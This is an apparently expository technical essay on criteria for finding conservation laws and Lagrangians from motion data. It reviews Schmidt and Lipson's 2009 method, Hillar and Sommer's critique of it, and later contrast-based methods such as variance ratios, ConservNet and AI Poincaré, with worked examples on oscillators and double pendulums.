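Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, work out what each sign rewards. With the correct sign, every differentiable function of the energy passes. With the flipped sign, a Lagrangian passes if its kinetic energy is a plain sum of terms such as ½mv². For a single weight with potential energy V(x), the flipped condition then becomes

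m dv/dt = −dV/dx

which is Newton's second law. The kinetic energy of a double pendulum also contains a product of the two angular velocities, so Hillar and Sommer conclude that this method cannot find its Lagrangian. The 2009 paper reports both energies and Lagrangians for its systems, but the formula that the supplement gives for the double pendulum is the energy.

To find only conserved quantities, one can keep the sign fixed or check afterwards that the formula stays constant. v² − x² fails the second check because its variance over a full swing is 0.5. The supplement also mentions taking the absolute value of both slopes. In that version, x² + v² and v² − x² both score zero, and a preference for short formulas cannot separate them because both have seven nodes.

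### Rows with a zero denominator

The supplement's rule is to discard any row whose denominator is exactly zero. This is reasonable for an isolated row. For instance, when the weight passes through its rest position, its velocity is momentarily steady, so the data slope has no finite value.

For the constant 5, however, ∂f/∂x is zero in every row, so the rule discards them all. If the program then divides the empty sum by the original number of rows, the result is 0, the best possible score. If it divides by the number of rows that remain, the result is 0/0, and the ranking depends on how the software compares an undefined number with ordinary ones. The rule must therefore also count any candidate with no rows left as failed.

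The same gap would let through formulas that are not nearly constant. The candidate f = v varies between −1 and 1, but it does not depend on x, so all its implied slopes have a zero denominator. Using dv/dx instead of dx/dv only moves the problem to formulas that depend on x alone.

Programmers have closed the gap in different ways. In the code of HeuristicLab, an open-source optimisation package, a row in which both partial derivatives are almost zero gets the same penalty as an implied slope of 0. A constant then scores −0.93 on the oscillator, the same as 1/(1000 + x²). This is much worse than the law's score but slightly better than that of x + v, so constants could still survive early in a search. If only ∂f/∂x is almost zero, as with f = v, the row's penalty is 1,000,000. The tolerance around zero matters because rounding can leave the derivative of an identity slightly different from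 zero, and the ratio of two rounding errors can be any number.

Ruijter's program checks its final formulas with a separate validation score. This score ignores rows where the gradient is zero, but returns infinity if that excludes more than 5% of the rows. NASA's *bingo.symbolic_regression package* documents a related score based on the angle between the gradient and the motion. The user can require a minimum number of non-zero terms in that score.

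### Tests on curves and simulated systems

In their 2010 chapter, Schmidt and Lipson tested the criterion on six problems, with 20 independent trials of each, and every trial found the correct equation. The circle took less than a minute on average. An elliptic curve, a sphere and a pendulum took five to ten minutes each, and a pendulum hanging from a spring took one to two hours. The method also worked after they shuffled the rows to remove the time order, because they could estimate the slopes by fitting a surface to neighbouring points.

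The supplement traces one successful search, for the equation of an ellipse. It began with the random formula x + x − c − y, where c is a constant, which scored −1.42. One step added the term (x − x), and a later formula contained the factor (x + y − x), which equals y. The search ended at y·y + c·x·x with a score of −0.005. Searches ended at x − x when the score measured closeness to zero, but here the term was redundant but harmless, because on its own it has no slope to match.

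Chen and colleagues tested a derivative score with their own search program, in 30 runs per problem. Their score differs from the original because it adds the average squared value of the formula to the slope error. With 500 data points, the program found the circle and a hyperbola in all 30 runs and an elliptic curve in 20. It never found the sphere, even with 1,000 points. With 20 points, it found the circle in 22 runs. With six points, neighbouring points were so far apart that the line between them no longer followed the curve, and all 90 runs on the three plane curves failed.

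These results support the criterion for simple curves with dense data, but the perfect record in 2010 is partly due to the rest of Schmidt and Lipson's program. NASA also offers a version of their score with the sign corrected, but warns in the documentation that this version could not reproduce the published results and may be implemented incorrectly.

### The air tracks and pendulums

In the 2009 experiments, Schmidt and Lipson recorded the motion of real equipment. They used a pendulum, a double pendulum and two setups on an air track, where weights slide on a cushion of air almost without friction. One setup had a single weight between two springs, and the other had two weights joined by three springs. Cameras followed infrared markers on the moving parts, and software calculated the velocities and accelerations from the positions.

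The search kept 2,048 formulas, spread over 32 processor cores. It could combine variables and constants by addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine, using up to 128 operations. The table shows roughly how long it took to find the energy laws from positions and velocities.

| System | Rows of data | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, two springs | 870 | 10 minutes |
| Pendulum | 556 | 15 minutes |
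| Two weights, three springs | 495 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Double pendulum | 1,520 | 1 to 2 days |

The second air track and the double pendulum each have four state variables, so they need an extension of the two-variable score. The published formula for that extension is in dispute.

Noise accounted for much of the computing time. Simulated versions of the two larger systems, with perfect measurements, took about a tenth as much. The researchers also cut the double-pendulum search from 30–40 hours to 7 or 8 by starting it with rearranged terms from the laws of the simpler systems.

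The variables supplied largely determined which kind of law the program found. Given only the pendulum's positions, it returned the equation of a circle, which describes the path of the bob but not its speed. Adding velocities led to energy laws, and adding accelerations led to the equation of motion for the single weight and the pendulum.

### The approximate momentum law

The angular-momentum law that the search returned from fast recordings of the double pendulum shows that a formula can predict slopes well and still be wrong. The law fitted because of the relative size of the terms in the energy. In units where both masses, both arm lengths and the strength of gravity equal 1, Adriazola and colleagues write the energy as

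ω₁² + ½ω₂² + ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − 2 cos θ₁ − cos θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the arms and ω₁ and ω₂ their angular velocities. The last two terms come from gravity and together never leave the range from −3 to 3. The other terms grow with the square of the speed.

The angular momentum about the pivot, in the same units, is

2ω₁ + ω₂ + (ω₁ + ω₂) cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

Only gravity can change the angular momentum, at a rate of −2 sin θ₁ − sin θ₂, whose magnitude never exceeds 3. If both arms point the same way and turn at 10 radians per unit of time, the angular momentum is about 50, and gravity changes it by about 0.6, or 1.2%, in half a turn. *Dynamics of a double pendulum with distributed mass* (2008) describes the limiting case without gravity, where no torque acts on the pendulum and the angular momentum is exactly constant. On recordings of fast motion, the momentum formula therefore predicts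 the slopes nearly as well as the energy formula does, and it needs no terms for gravity.

The chaos in these recordings was evidence against the momentum law. The 2008 paper points out that a double pendulum that conserved both energy and angular momentum could not move chaotically. According to *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum* (2026), the motion becomes regular again at very high energies, where gravity is negligible. Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum moved fast enough for the momentum law to fit well, but not exactly. Their score could not take the chaos into account because it compares slopes row by row.

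The search went wrong in a different way on slow recordings. *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum* (2023) explains that for small swings the equations of motion reduce to a pair of easily solved linear equations. The small-angle formulas fit this motion almost exactly.

Schmidt and Lipson's slow recordings covered an even narrower range of motion, because the two arms swung in phase. For equal masses and lengths, ω₂ then stays at about 1.41 times ω₁. The term that couples the arms, ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂), is therefore nearly equal to 1.41ω₁², so changing the coefficient of ω₁² can make up for leaving it out. This explains why the search returned energy terms without the coupling.

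Combining the two kinds of recording removed both shortcuts without changing the score or the search program. In a slow swing, gravity reverses the angular momentum twice per period, so the momentum law fails badly on the slow rows. The small-angle formulas fail on the fast rows, where the arms turn through large angles and ω₂ is no longer a fixed multiple of ω₁. Only the exact energy law fits all the rows.

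Ordinary validation would not have had this effect. The program already measured accuracy on withheld rows, but rows withheld from a fast recording also describe fast motion, so the momentum law predicts them just as well.

### The final choice by a person

The program returned about ten formulas for each system. To pick one, the researchers looked for a cliff, a length at which accuracy jumps and after which longer formulas add little. For the double pendulum, the cliff came at 32 nodes. Formulas almost twice as long were only marginally more accurate, and they tended to consist of the exact law plus small terms that compensated for noise.

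In every 2009 experiment, the formula at the cliff was an exact law. This is good evidence for the rule on systems of this kind, although the cliff was less distinct for the two weights on three springs. The researchers could confirm each choice because physicists already knew the energy laws of all four devices. The list for the double pendulum also included the momentum law, which is shorter than the energy law and less accurate. A reader has to know about gravity and torque to recognise the momentum law as an approximation that holds at high speed.

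In Physics World's *Algorithm discovers physical laws* (2009), Lipson says that scientists using the program still have to choose which data to collect and which building blocks to allow, and then interpret the results.

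## The published formula for more variables scores every function alike

The slope between two variables does not describe the whole motion of a system with four variables, such as the double pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 supplement gives another formula that extends the derivative-pair criterion to such systems. Hillar and Sommer proved that this formula, as they read it, gives a perfect score to every function for which it is defined.

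### Measured slopes inside the candidate's derivatives

Schmidt and Lipson explain the extension with a sphere, f = x² + y² + z². The ordinary partial derivative of f with respect to x is 2x, which treats y and z as fixed. On a path across the sphere, however, y and z change along with x. The chain rule adds their contributions:

δf/δx = 2x + 2y (δy/δx) + 2z (δz/δx)

The candidate formula doesn't provide δy/δx or δz/δx, so the program inserts the slopes Δy/Δx and Δz/Δx from the data. Schmidt and Lipson add that not every variable has to depend on every other. With three variables they link one pair, and with four variables they link two pairs. They call this choice the *pairing*. If x is linked to y, the derivative becomes

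δf/δx = 2x + 2y (Δy/Δx)

The program calculates δf/δy in the same way, divides it by δf/δx to get the implied slope δx/δy, and compares this with the measured slope Δx/Δy. It scores the error with the same logarithmic formula as before. The program repeats the calculation for each pairing and keeps the worst result, an approach that Schmidt and Lipson found worked best in practice.

### The proof

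Hillar and Sommer assume that the two linked variables are also the two whose slope the program compares. Write fₓ and f_y for the ordinary partial derivatives, and s for the measured slope Δx/Δy, so that Δy/Δx is 1/s. The two extended derivatives are then

δf/δy = f_y + fₓs  and  δf/δx = fₓ + f_y/s

and the implied slope is

δx/δy = (f_y + fₓs) / (fₓ + f_y/s)

  = s · (f_y/s + fₓ) / (fₓ + f_y/s)

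  = s

The top line inserts the definitions. The next line factors s out of the numerator, which leaves the same sum in the numerator and denominator. The sums cancel, and only the measured slope remains.

The argument holds for any f whose partial derivatives exist, provided the denominator is not zero. For every such f, the implied slope matches the data in every row, so the score is 0, the highest possible value. Taking the worst pairing makes no difference, because every pairing scores 0. A *flat score* like this gives every candidate the same value, so it cannot guide a search.

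Both extended derivatives contain the same quantity, fₓ(dx/dt) + f_y(dy/dt), the rate at which the candidate function f changes through x and y. One derivative divides it by dx/dt and the other by dy/dt. This quantity is the only part that depends on f, and it cancels when one derivative is divided by the other.

If that quantity is zero, the ratio is 0/0. This happens for constants and for a true invariant of the two variables. On perfect data from the frictionless oscillator, the formula would give x + v a perfect score and leave the score of x² + v² undefined. Schmidt and Lipson do not need the extension for this system, because the ordinary criterion covers two variables and the proof does not affect it.

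### The double pendulum

One example is a double pendulum with equal masses and arm lengths, in the units used earlier. At one moment the upper arm hangs straight down, the lower arm is horizontal (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 90°), and the angular velocities are ω₁ = 2 and ω₂ = 1. The measured slope Δθ₁/Δθ₂ is therefore 2.

Now let the candidate be f = θ₁, the angle of the upper arm. Its partial derivatives are 1 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₂. With these two variables linked,

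δf/δθ₂ = 0 + 1 × 2 = 2  and  δf/δθ₁ = 1 + 0 × ½ = 1

The implied slope is 2, which matches exactly even though θ₁ is not conserved. The same happens in every row where the slope is defined. This candidate gives 0/0 for a pairing that leaves out θ₁, but θ₁ + θ₂ + ω₁ + ω₂ contains all four variables, so it scores perfectly whichever two the program links and compares.

Schmidt and Lipson tested the formula in the supplement on the energy of the double pendulum. They linked θ₁ with θ₂, calculated the implied slope and simplified it to Δθ₁/Δθ₂. They took the agreement to confirm that the expression was correct, but Hillar and Sommer point out that any function would have passed the test.

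The formula in that test is itself an example. Schmidt and Lipson had removed the coefficients from the energy, leaving

ω₁² + ω₂² + ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − cos θ₁ − cos θ₂

With equal masses and arms, the energy has a coefficient of ½ on ω₂² and 2 on cos θ₁. Without these coefficients, the formula is not conserved. At the moment described above, the equations of motion give angular accelerations of 0.5 for the upper arm and −5 for the lower one. The formula's value falls by 5 per unit of time, but its implied slope between θ₁ and θ₂ is still exactly 2.

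### The oscillator test

Hillar and Sommer also compared the published formula with a score of their own on real data. Their score uses Hamilton's equations, which derive a system's motion from its *Hamiltonian*, usually its energy written in terms of positions and momenta. For each position x and velocity v, it adds the absolute values of two errors,

∂f/∂v − dx/dt  and  ∂f/∂x + dv/dt

and puts the sum into the same kind of logarithmic average. The rates of change come from the data, so this search has a target that the candidate can't influence. The constant 5 fails because its derivatives are zero while the weight moves. Multiples of the energy fail too, which removes many redundant answers.

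Hillar and Sommer's test used the motion-tracking data that Schmidt and Lipson had published for the single weight on the air track. The candidates had the form αv² + βxv² + γx². The new score was best at α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 3, which is the energy of an oscillator whose stiffness is 6 times its mass. Hillar and Sommer then plotted both scores over a two-dimensional slice of the possible coefficients. Their score peaked at the energy, while the published formula gave the same value across the whole slice.

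They report that the ordinary ratio of partial derivatives was also best at these coefficients. Constant factors cancel in that ratio, so every non-zero multiple of the energy must score the same as the energy itself. The test confirms the algebra on noisy data, but it does not show that the 2009 program failed on this system, for which Schmidt and Lipson had the two-variable score.

The new score treats velocity as momentum, which works for a weight of unit mass but not for a more complicated system like the double pendulum. There, the momentum that belongs to θ₁ is 2ω₁ + ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂). A user would have to supply this quantity in place of ω₁, which requires knowing the masses and arm lengths.

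### Another reading of the formula

A score that is the same for every function could not have guided a search to the 32-node energy law of the double pendulum, so the program must have calculated something other than the formula as Hillar and Sommer read it.

The supplement can be read another way, because Schmidt and Lipson do not require the program to compare slopes between linked variables. In the sphere example, they allow x to be linked with z when the program compares the slope between x and y. For the double pendulum, one could link θ₁ with θ₂ and ω₁ with ω₂, then compare the slope between θ₁ and ω₁. Schmidt and Lipson mention checking other combinations of this kind numerically.

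The measured slopes no longer cancel in this version. One extended derivative sums the changes in f due to the two angles, and the other sums those due to the two velocities. With the missing minus sign restored to the published ratio, the implied slope matches the data only if all these changes add up to zero, which is the gradient condition for an invariant in all four variables.

This reading would also explain why using the worst pairing worked best. Pairings of the kind in Hillar and Sommer's proof always score 0, so the program uses another pairing if one scores lower.

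The table shows both readings for the double pendulum at the moment described above. The last column uses the ordinary partial derivatives, with no inserted slopes.

| Candidate | θ₁ against θ₂, linked (data slope 2) | θ₁ against ω₁, other pairs linked (data slope 4) | θ₁ against ω₁, no inserted slopes (data slope 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Energy without its coefficients | 2 | 10.7 | −2 |
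| Angular momentum | 2 | 5.3 | −0.7 |
| θ₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle version singles out the energy. Hillar and Sommer complain that Schmidt and Lipson use terms such as "dependent" and "symbolic derivative" in nonstandard ways without defining them clearly. These columns differ because of that kind of ambiguity.

### Hillar and Sommer's reconstruction

Hillar and Sommer suggest that the program compared ordinary partial derivatives, as in the last column, with either sign. For a position x and its velocity y, the version with the correct sign rewards candidates that satisfy

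(dy/dt)(∂f/∂y) + y(∂f/∂x) = 0

For a unit mass with Hamiltonian H, Hamilton's equations are ∂H/∂y = y and ∂H/∂x = −dy/dt. Substituting them gives y(dy/dt) − y(dy/dt) = 0, so the energy passes. Powers of the energy also pass, but Hillar and Sommer suppose that the program returned the energy itself because the limit on formula size favoured short expressions.

With the flipped sign, some Lagrangians (kinetic energy minus potential energy) pass, but the double pendulum's does not, because its kinetic energy contains the product ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

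Schmidt and Lipson's 2010 chapter supports the reconstruction. Its formula uses the ratio of ordinary partial derivatives, with no measured slopes inserted, even for a pendulum on a spring, which has four state variables.

But the reconstruction doesn't fully explain the published results. The product term that rules out the double pendulum's Lagrangian also gives the wrong slope for its exact energy, because velocity and momentum are no longer interchangeable. In the table, the energy implies a slope of −2 where the data give 4. The spring pendulum's kinetic energy also contains a product, of the squared length and the squared angular velocity, so the ordinary ratio for the length and its rate of change misses the measured slope whenever the length and the angle are both changing. Yet Schmidt and Lipson report finding that system's energy in all 20 trials.

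In the supplement, Schmidt and Lipson state that they calculated fitness with variations of the many-variable formula, changing its signs or taking absolute values. This statement and the double-pendulum result fit the reading in which the linked and compared pairs differ better than they fit Hillar and Sommer's reconstruction. The supplement came with the datasets and a film but not the program, so the question remains open. NASA's difficulty in reproducing the results is understandable, since the published formulas allow several calculations.

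### Did the criterion contain physics?

Schmidt and Lipson write in the abstract of their 2009 paper that the laws were found "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer conclude that this appears to be false. In their reconstruction, a perfect score depends on a consequence of Hamilton's equations or, with the flipped sign, on Newton's second law.

Their objection is too strong when the sign is correct. If y is the rate of change of x, the condition above is the chain rule for a function of two variables that stays constant. Hamilton's equations imply this condition, but a function can satisfy it and still violate them, as the cube of x² + v² does.

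The two-variable criterion also works on data that have nothing to do with mechanics. The 2010 trials included circles and elliptic curves. A standard model of prey x and predators y gives another example:

dx/dt = x(1 − y)  and  dy/dt = y(x − 1)

Here x − ln x + y − ln y stays constant, and the criterion would give it a perfect score without reference to forces or masses.

The objection is much stronger for the flipped sign, which does not test whether a formula stays constant. Someone who chooses this sign to find Lagrangians has put part of the physics into the score.

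Schmidt and Lipson also built physical knowledge into the set-up. They chose which variables to provide, described the pendulums by their angles, supplied sine and cosine, and combined slow recordings with fast ones. The program did not start with the energy law of any device, except when they deliberately reused terms from simpler systems. Their claim is fair if it means that, but too broad as a description of the whole experiment.

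### The rejected comment and its reception

Hillar and Sommer submitted their criticism to *Science* as a technical comment, which the journal eventually rejected for reasons they do not report. The rejection doesn't affect the proof, which readers can check in a few lines, though a referee could reasonably have objected that the supplement allows other pairings.

William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming lists an earlier four-page version, Hillar and Sommer's *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009). The entry points to a 2009 rebuttal filed under Schmidt's name.

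*A Review of Data-Driven Discovery for Dynamic Systems* (2022) describes the comparison of derivatives and still refers readers to the 2009 supplement for systems with more than two variables. A programmer who copies the supplement's worked example, with θ₁ and θ₂ both linked and compared, will get the same score for every function.

### A search designed for Lagrangians

Hillar and Sommer proposed a separate score for Lagrangians, based on the Euler–Lagrange equation. This is the rule that turns a Lagrangian L into an equation of motion:

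d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂x = 0

For the oscillator, L = ½v² − ½x² gives dv/dt + x = 0, which is the correct equation of motion. Unlike the condition with the flipped sign, this rule also works for the double pendulum. But a score that measures only how close the rule's left-hand side is to zero allows trivial solutions again. The derivatives of the constant 5 are all zero, so it satisfies the rule perfectly for any data.

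Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, turned the idea into a working search. They square the left-hand side and sum the result over the recording and all coordinates. They then deal with two kinds of unwanted candidate.

One kind of trivial solution is numerically tiny, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰θ. To exclude it, they square the two terms of the equation separately, add the results and require the total to be close to 1. A correct Lagrangian can always meet this requirement, because multiplying it by a constant does not change the motion it predicts.

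The other kind, such as L = θⁿ(dθ/dt), satisfies the equation on every possible path. The derivative of L with respect to the velocity is θⁿ, which changes at the rate nθⁿ⁻¹(dθ/dt). Its derivative with respect to θ equals that rate, so the two terms always cancel. L is the counterpart of an identity such as sin²(x) + cos²(x), even though its value varies.

To catch these candidates, Hills and colleagues use a control trajectory that the system could not follow. In all their experiments, each coordinate of the control moves at a constant velocity of 0.1. A useful Lagrangian should satisfy the equation on the recording and violate it on the control. The complete score, which the search minimises, is

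S = U(N) · U(C) · (D + ε)/(C + ε)

Here D is the total squared error on the recording, C is the same total on the control, and N is the sum that measures size. The constant ε is typically 10⁻¹⁰. The function U(x) = [ln(x + ε)]² + 1 is smallest when x is about 1. Including U(C) stops the search from choosing a candidate that fits the recording badly and the control even worse.

On perfect data, a correct Lagrangian with N and C near 1 scores about 10⁻¹⁰. If θⁿ(dθ/dt) has the right size, its N is 1 but its D and C are both zero, so the fraction equals 1 and U(C) raises the score to about 531. The constant 5 also has N = 0 and scores about 280,000. These high scores strongly steer the search away from both functions.

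The control must not be a possible motion of the system. A weight sliding on an air track without springs moves at constant velocity, so its correct Lagrangian, ½v², would satisfy the equation on the control and score badly. The user needs to know enough about the system to avoid such a control.

For most of their tests, Hills and colleagues used polynomials in the positions and velocities. Before the search began, they removed constants and terms of the form qⁿ(dq/dt), where q is any coordinate. The program starts with the smallest useful polynomial and adjusts its coefficients to minimise the score. It then solves the resulting equations of motion and checks whether they reproduce the training data. If they don't, it tries a larger polynomial.

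The program correctly predicted how simulated recordings of five systems, including a double pendulum and an ion trap, continued. For the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear spring, it found the textbook Lagrangian in less than five seconds, with coefficients correct to six decimal places. It also made accurate predictions for two weights on three springs after the researchers added noise of about 5% of the amplitude.

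The polynomials for the two pendulums were less general. They predicted motion well near the amplitude used for training but failed at other amplitudes. Training on several amplitudes of the single pendulum took about 15 times as long and produced a larger polynomial that worked over a much wider range of amplitudes.

A search over expression trees with sine and cosine found the exact form for the single pendulum,

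L = 0.25(dθ/dt)² + 2.0 cos θ

This often took many hours, and the researchers had to restrict the building blocks to expressions likely to appear in Lagrangians. They couldn't get any result for the double pendulum with this method on the computers they had.

Hills and colleagues openly build physics into the score through the Euler–Lagrange equation, which expresses the principle of least action. That principle covers a wide range of physical systems but not every dataset. They cite Hillar and Sommer's criticism of the 2009 Lagrangian claim and note that Schmidt and Lipson did not repeat the claim in their 2010 chapter.

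## Criteria that require contrast

Hills and colleagues excluded trivial Lagrangians by requiring a candidate to fail on a path that the system could not follow. A *contrast criterion* applies the same idea to invariants. It requires a formula to stay constant within a trajectory but differ between trajectories or on altered data, which rules out formulas that have the same value everywhere. Researchers have produced this contrast in several ways, and the choice largely determines which other trivial formulas still pass.

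### Variance within and between trajectories

The *variance ratio* needs at least two recordings of the same system from different starting points. The program calculates the candidate's variance within each recording and averages the results. It then takes the candidate's mean on each recording and calculates the variance of these means:

R = (average variance within trajectories) / (variance between trajectory means)

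Lower is better. *From Data to Laws*, which trains a neural network on this ratio, traces it to earlier work on biological regulation.

Two recordings of the frictionless oscillator cover complete swings, one after release at x = 1 and the other after release at x = 2. The law x² + v² equals 1 throughout the first and 4 throughout the second, so its variance within each recording is zero. The means 1 and 4 have a variance of 2.25, so R = 0/2.25 = 0.

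The variance of x² is 0.125 on the small swing and 2 on the large one, or 1.0625 on average. Its means are 0.5 and 2, which have a variance of 0.5625, so R = 1.89. For 1000 + x, the average variance within the recordings is 1.25, but the mean is 1000 on both, so the denominator is zero and R is infinite. This candidate scored better than the law when the score divided the spread by the average, but it ranks last under R. The near-constant 1/(1000 + x²) scores 1.89, the same as x², because shrinking a formula reduces both variances by the same factor.

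Measurement errors have less effect than before. Random errors of 0.01 in position and velocity raise R for the law to only about 0.0004.

The constant 5 gives 0/0, which the programmer has to handle explicitly. Adding a tiny number to the denominator, a common way to avoid division by zero, would be a mistake here because the constant would then score zero, the best possible result. Adding the same number to the numerator as well gives the constant a score of 1.

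Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2023) use a related loss in *ConCerNet*. For each recorded state, they add up the squared differences between the candidate's value there and its values on the same trajectory, then divide by the corresponding sum over all trajectories. They prove that, under certain conditions, any function of the true invariant is a local minimum of an idealised version of this loss. Adding a small amount of a function that averages to zero over each set of states with the same invariant value increases the loss. Training could still end in a different minimum. The proof also assumes that the program can compare a state with all others that share its invariant value, but in practice it can identify only those on the same trajectory. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard, penalising candidates whose starting values vary too little between trajectories.

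A slowly changing variable can pass these tests if the recordings are short. If both recordings of the oscillator stop 0.1 time units after release, the candidate f = x scores about 0.00002 on perfect data. With measurement errors of 0.01, x and x² + v² both score about 0.0004, so the ratio no longer separates them.

Parameters can also satisfy these criteria trivially. If the experimenter uses springs of different stiffness and includes stiffness as a column in the table, that column is constant within each recording but differs between recordings. It therefore gets a perfect score of zero without describing any motion.

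Even when the ratio finds a real law, the result may be weak evidence about the model that supplied the data. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) looked for a conserved quantity in the internal states of DreamerV3, a system that learns a predictive model of its surroundings. For a pendulum, the quantities found in three trained models had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the energy. But four of six untrained models, whose parameters were random, also exceeded the threshold of 0.7 taken from earlier work. Energy is practically the only quantity in this system that is constant within a trajectory and differs between trajectories, so a search can find it in any internal state that preserves the angle and the velocity. Consistency across models was better evidence of learning, because the correlations for the untrained models ranged from 0.170 to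 0.908.

### Noise added to the recorded states

ConservNet, the neural network that Ha and Jeong designed, can learn from a single trajectory because it creates its own contrast. During training, the program adds random noise to the recorded states and compares the network's outputs with and without it. The loss for one trajectory is

Var(F(z)) + |Q − Var(F(z + ε))|

where z is the recorded state, F is the network's output, ε is the noise and Q is a constant, set to 1. The first term is an ordinary constancy score. The second is smallest when the output on the noisy states has a variance of Q. Without a fixed target, the network could lower the loss indefinitely by amplifying its output.

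When Ha and Jeong trained the network on the first term alone, the loss quickly fell to almost zero and the output was nearly constant. They then prove that a constant cannot be a minimum of the full loss. Its variance is zero with or without noise, so its loss is Q. As long as the noisy variance is below Q, the loss equals

Q + Var(F(z)) − Var(F(z + ε))

and any small change to F that increases the noisy variance more than the clean variance reduces it. Such a change always exists. For example, add δ times the position to the constant, where δ is a small number. The clean variance rises by δ² times the variance of the position. The noisy variance rises by the same amount plus δ² times the variance of the noise, so the loss drops below Q.

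This argument works for any system, including one that conserves nothing. It rules out constants without showing what will replace them. One can find out by multiplying each candidate by the factor that gives it the lowest loss. If noise increases the candidate's variance, this lowest loss is

Q · Var(F(z)) / Var(F(z + ε))

which is a variance ratio with noisy copies in place of other trajectories. Ha and Jeong used standard deviations instead of variances in practice, but that does not change the ranking on a single trajectory.

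The hardest test in the ConservNet paper used one of Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of a real double pendulum. ConservNet was trained on the first 654 of the recording's 818 rows. Its output stayed constant on the remaining rows but varied on noisy copies, and two-dimensional slices through the output resembled the energy formula.

However, noise also breaks relations between columns that hold regardless of how the system moves. Suppose a table describes a pendulum's angle by two columns, c = cos θ and s = sin θ. Then c² + s² equals 1 in every row, but it varies once noise changes c and s separately, so ConservNet would reward it as highly as the energy. The ratio between trajectories excludes c² + s², which equals 1 on all of them.

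### Surrogate data with the time link broken

In *Identifying dynamic regulation with machine learning using adversarial surrogates*, Teichner, Brenner and Meir (2025) look for quantities that living systems regulate. They extend an algorithm called IRAS, which searches for a combination of measurements that is stable over time but becomes unstable when the algorithm shuffles the combination's components. The shuffled data are an example of *surrogate data*, an artificial dataset that keeps some properties of the original and destroys others.

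Shuffling the oscillator's velocity column while leaving the positions in place pairs each position with a velocity from another moment. Neither x² nor 1000 + x contains v, so their variance does not change and the ratio of real to shuffled variance is 1. The law x² + v² is constant in the real data but has a variance of 0.25 in the shuffled data, so its ratio is 0.

The table compares three kinds of contrast on perfect data. The first column of scores uses the swings released at x = 1 and x = 2, and the others use only the smaller swing. The noise is spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, and Q is 1.

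| Candidate | Other trajectory | Added noise | Shuffled velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + v² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 1.89 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1/(1000 + x²) | 1.89 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1000 + x | infinite | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0/0 | 1 | 0/0 |

All three scores rank the law first. Added noise separates the law least clearly from x², because x² varies much more on the noisy states than on the recorded ones.

Teichner and colleagues extend IRAS to quantities that follow a moving target, such as body temperature over a day. Their program, IDRAS, learns a function of the measurements and a rule that predicts the function's next value from earlier ones. A constant is again a trivial solution, because it is perfectly predictable. To exclude it, the program creates surrogates by replacing the last observation in each sequence with one from a random moment. It then divides the variance of the prediction error on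 real sequences by the variance on surrogates.

Teichner and colleagues show that this ratio still has a trivial solution. A person's heart rate can change only so much in one second, but a surrogate may combine two readings that are far apart. A function whose error is zero for every possible change and non-zero for impossible ones therefore gets a perfect ratio of 0, although it describes only how fast a heart rate can change, not what the body regulates.

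Their remedy alternates between training the function to lower the ratio and resampling the surrogates until the function's errors have the same distribution as on the real data, which brings the ratio back to 1. Resampling removes surrogates with impossible changes, because the real data contain no such errors, so the program has to find another difference between the real data and the surrogates. It stops when it can no longer lower the ratio. The program recovered the known regulated quantities in simulations of protein interactions and of the bacterial life cycle. In another test with two independent regulated quantities, each run found one of them instead of a mixture.

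### Networks that tell trajectories apart

Classification can also provide contrast. *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) trains a Siamese network to classify whether two states belong to the same trajectory. Two identical copies of a network each reduce one state to a single number, and the classification depends only on the squared difference between the two numbers. If the copies return a constant, the difference is always zero and the classifier can do no better than chance.

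Wetzel and colleagues generated 50,000 pairs of states for a planet orbiting a star, with both states in each pair taken from the same orbit. They made another set by shuffling the second states among the pairs. They trained a network to tell the two sets apart, and it classified about 97% of new pairs correctly. When they fitted a polynomial to the number that each copy of the network returned for a state, the result was almost exactly a multiple of xv_y − yv_x, the planet's angular momentum.

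A classifier can do well without computing a conserved quantity. Its output may drift along a trajectory as long as it still separates most pairs. If the paired states are close together in time, position alone may be enough. A column that records a parameter would also work.

Training that rewards contrast can penalize a network for learning a true law. For example, two different orbits can have the same angular momentum, and the network is then penalized for correctly returning the same value for both. *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (Mebratie, Nather et al., 2024) points out that one cannot assume a law takes different values on different trajectories.

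Ha and Jeong also found this type of network unreliable. In two trials under identical conditions, it classified every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on new pairs was 99.75% in one trial and 50.03% in the other, which is no better than chance. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a later variant that creates the contrasting examples by deforming trajectories.

### A gradient that must have a direction

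AI Poincaré 2.0, a program by Liu and colleagues, gets its contrast from neighbouring states. It divides the candidate formula's gradient by the gradient's length, then checks that the result is perpendicular to the motion. A non-zero gradient perpendicular to the motion means that the formula stays constant along each trajectory but changes from one trajectory to the next. A constant formula has zero gradient, which cannot be divided by its length, and the division removes any advantage that a nearly constant formula would get from its small gradient.

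The symbolic search first runs a quick check at ten test states and rejects a formula if the cosine of the angle between gradient and motion exceeds 0.0001 at any of them. On the oscillator, 1/(1000 + x²) has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing at a random point on a circular trajectory, so the first test state almost always eliminates it. Formulas that pass at all ten states then get a full numerical or symbolic check.

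The method requires the equations of motion, and it accepts every local invariant that a network can represent. Three bodies moving in a plane under gravity have 12 state variables, and so up to 11 independent invariants. Physicists recognise only four of these as conservation laws: energy, angular momentum and the two components of total momentum. With no further restrictions, AI Poincaré 2.0 found 11. When Liu and colleagues allowed only sums in which each term involves a single body or depends on the distance between two bodies, the program found four.

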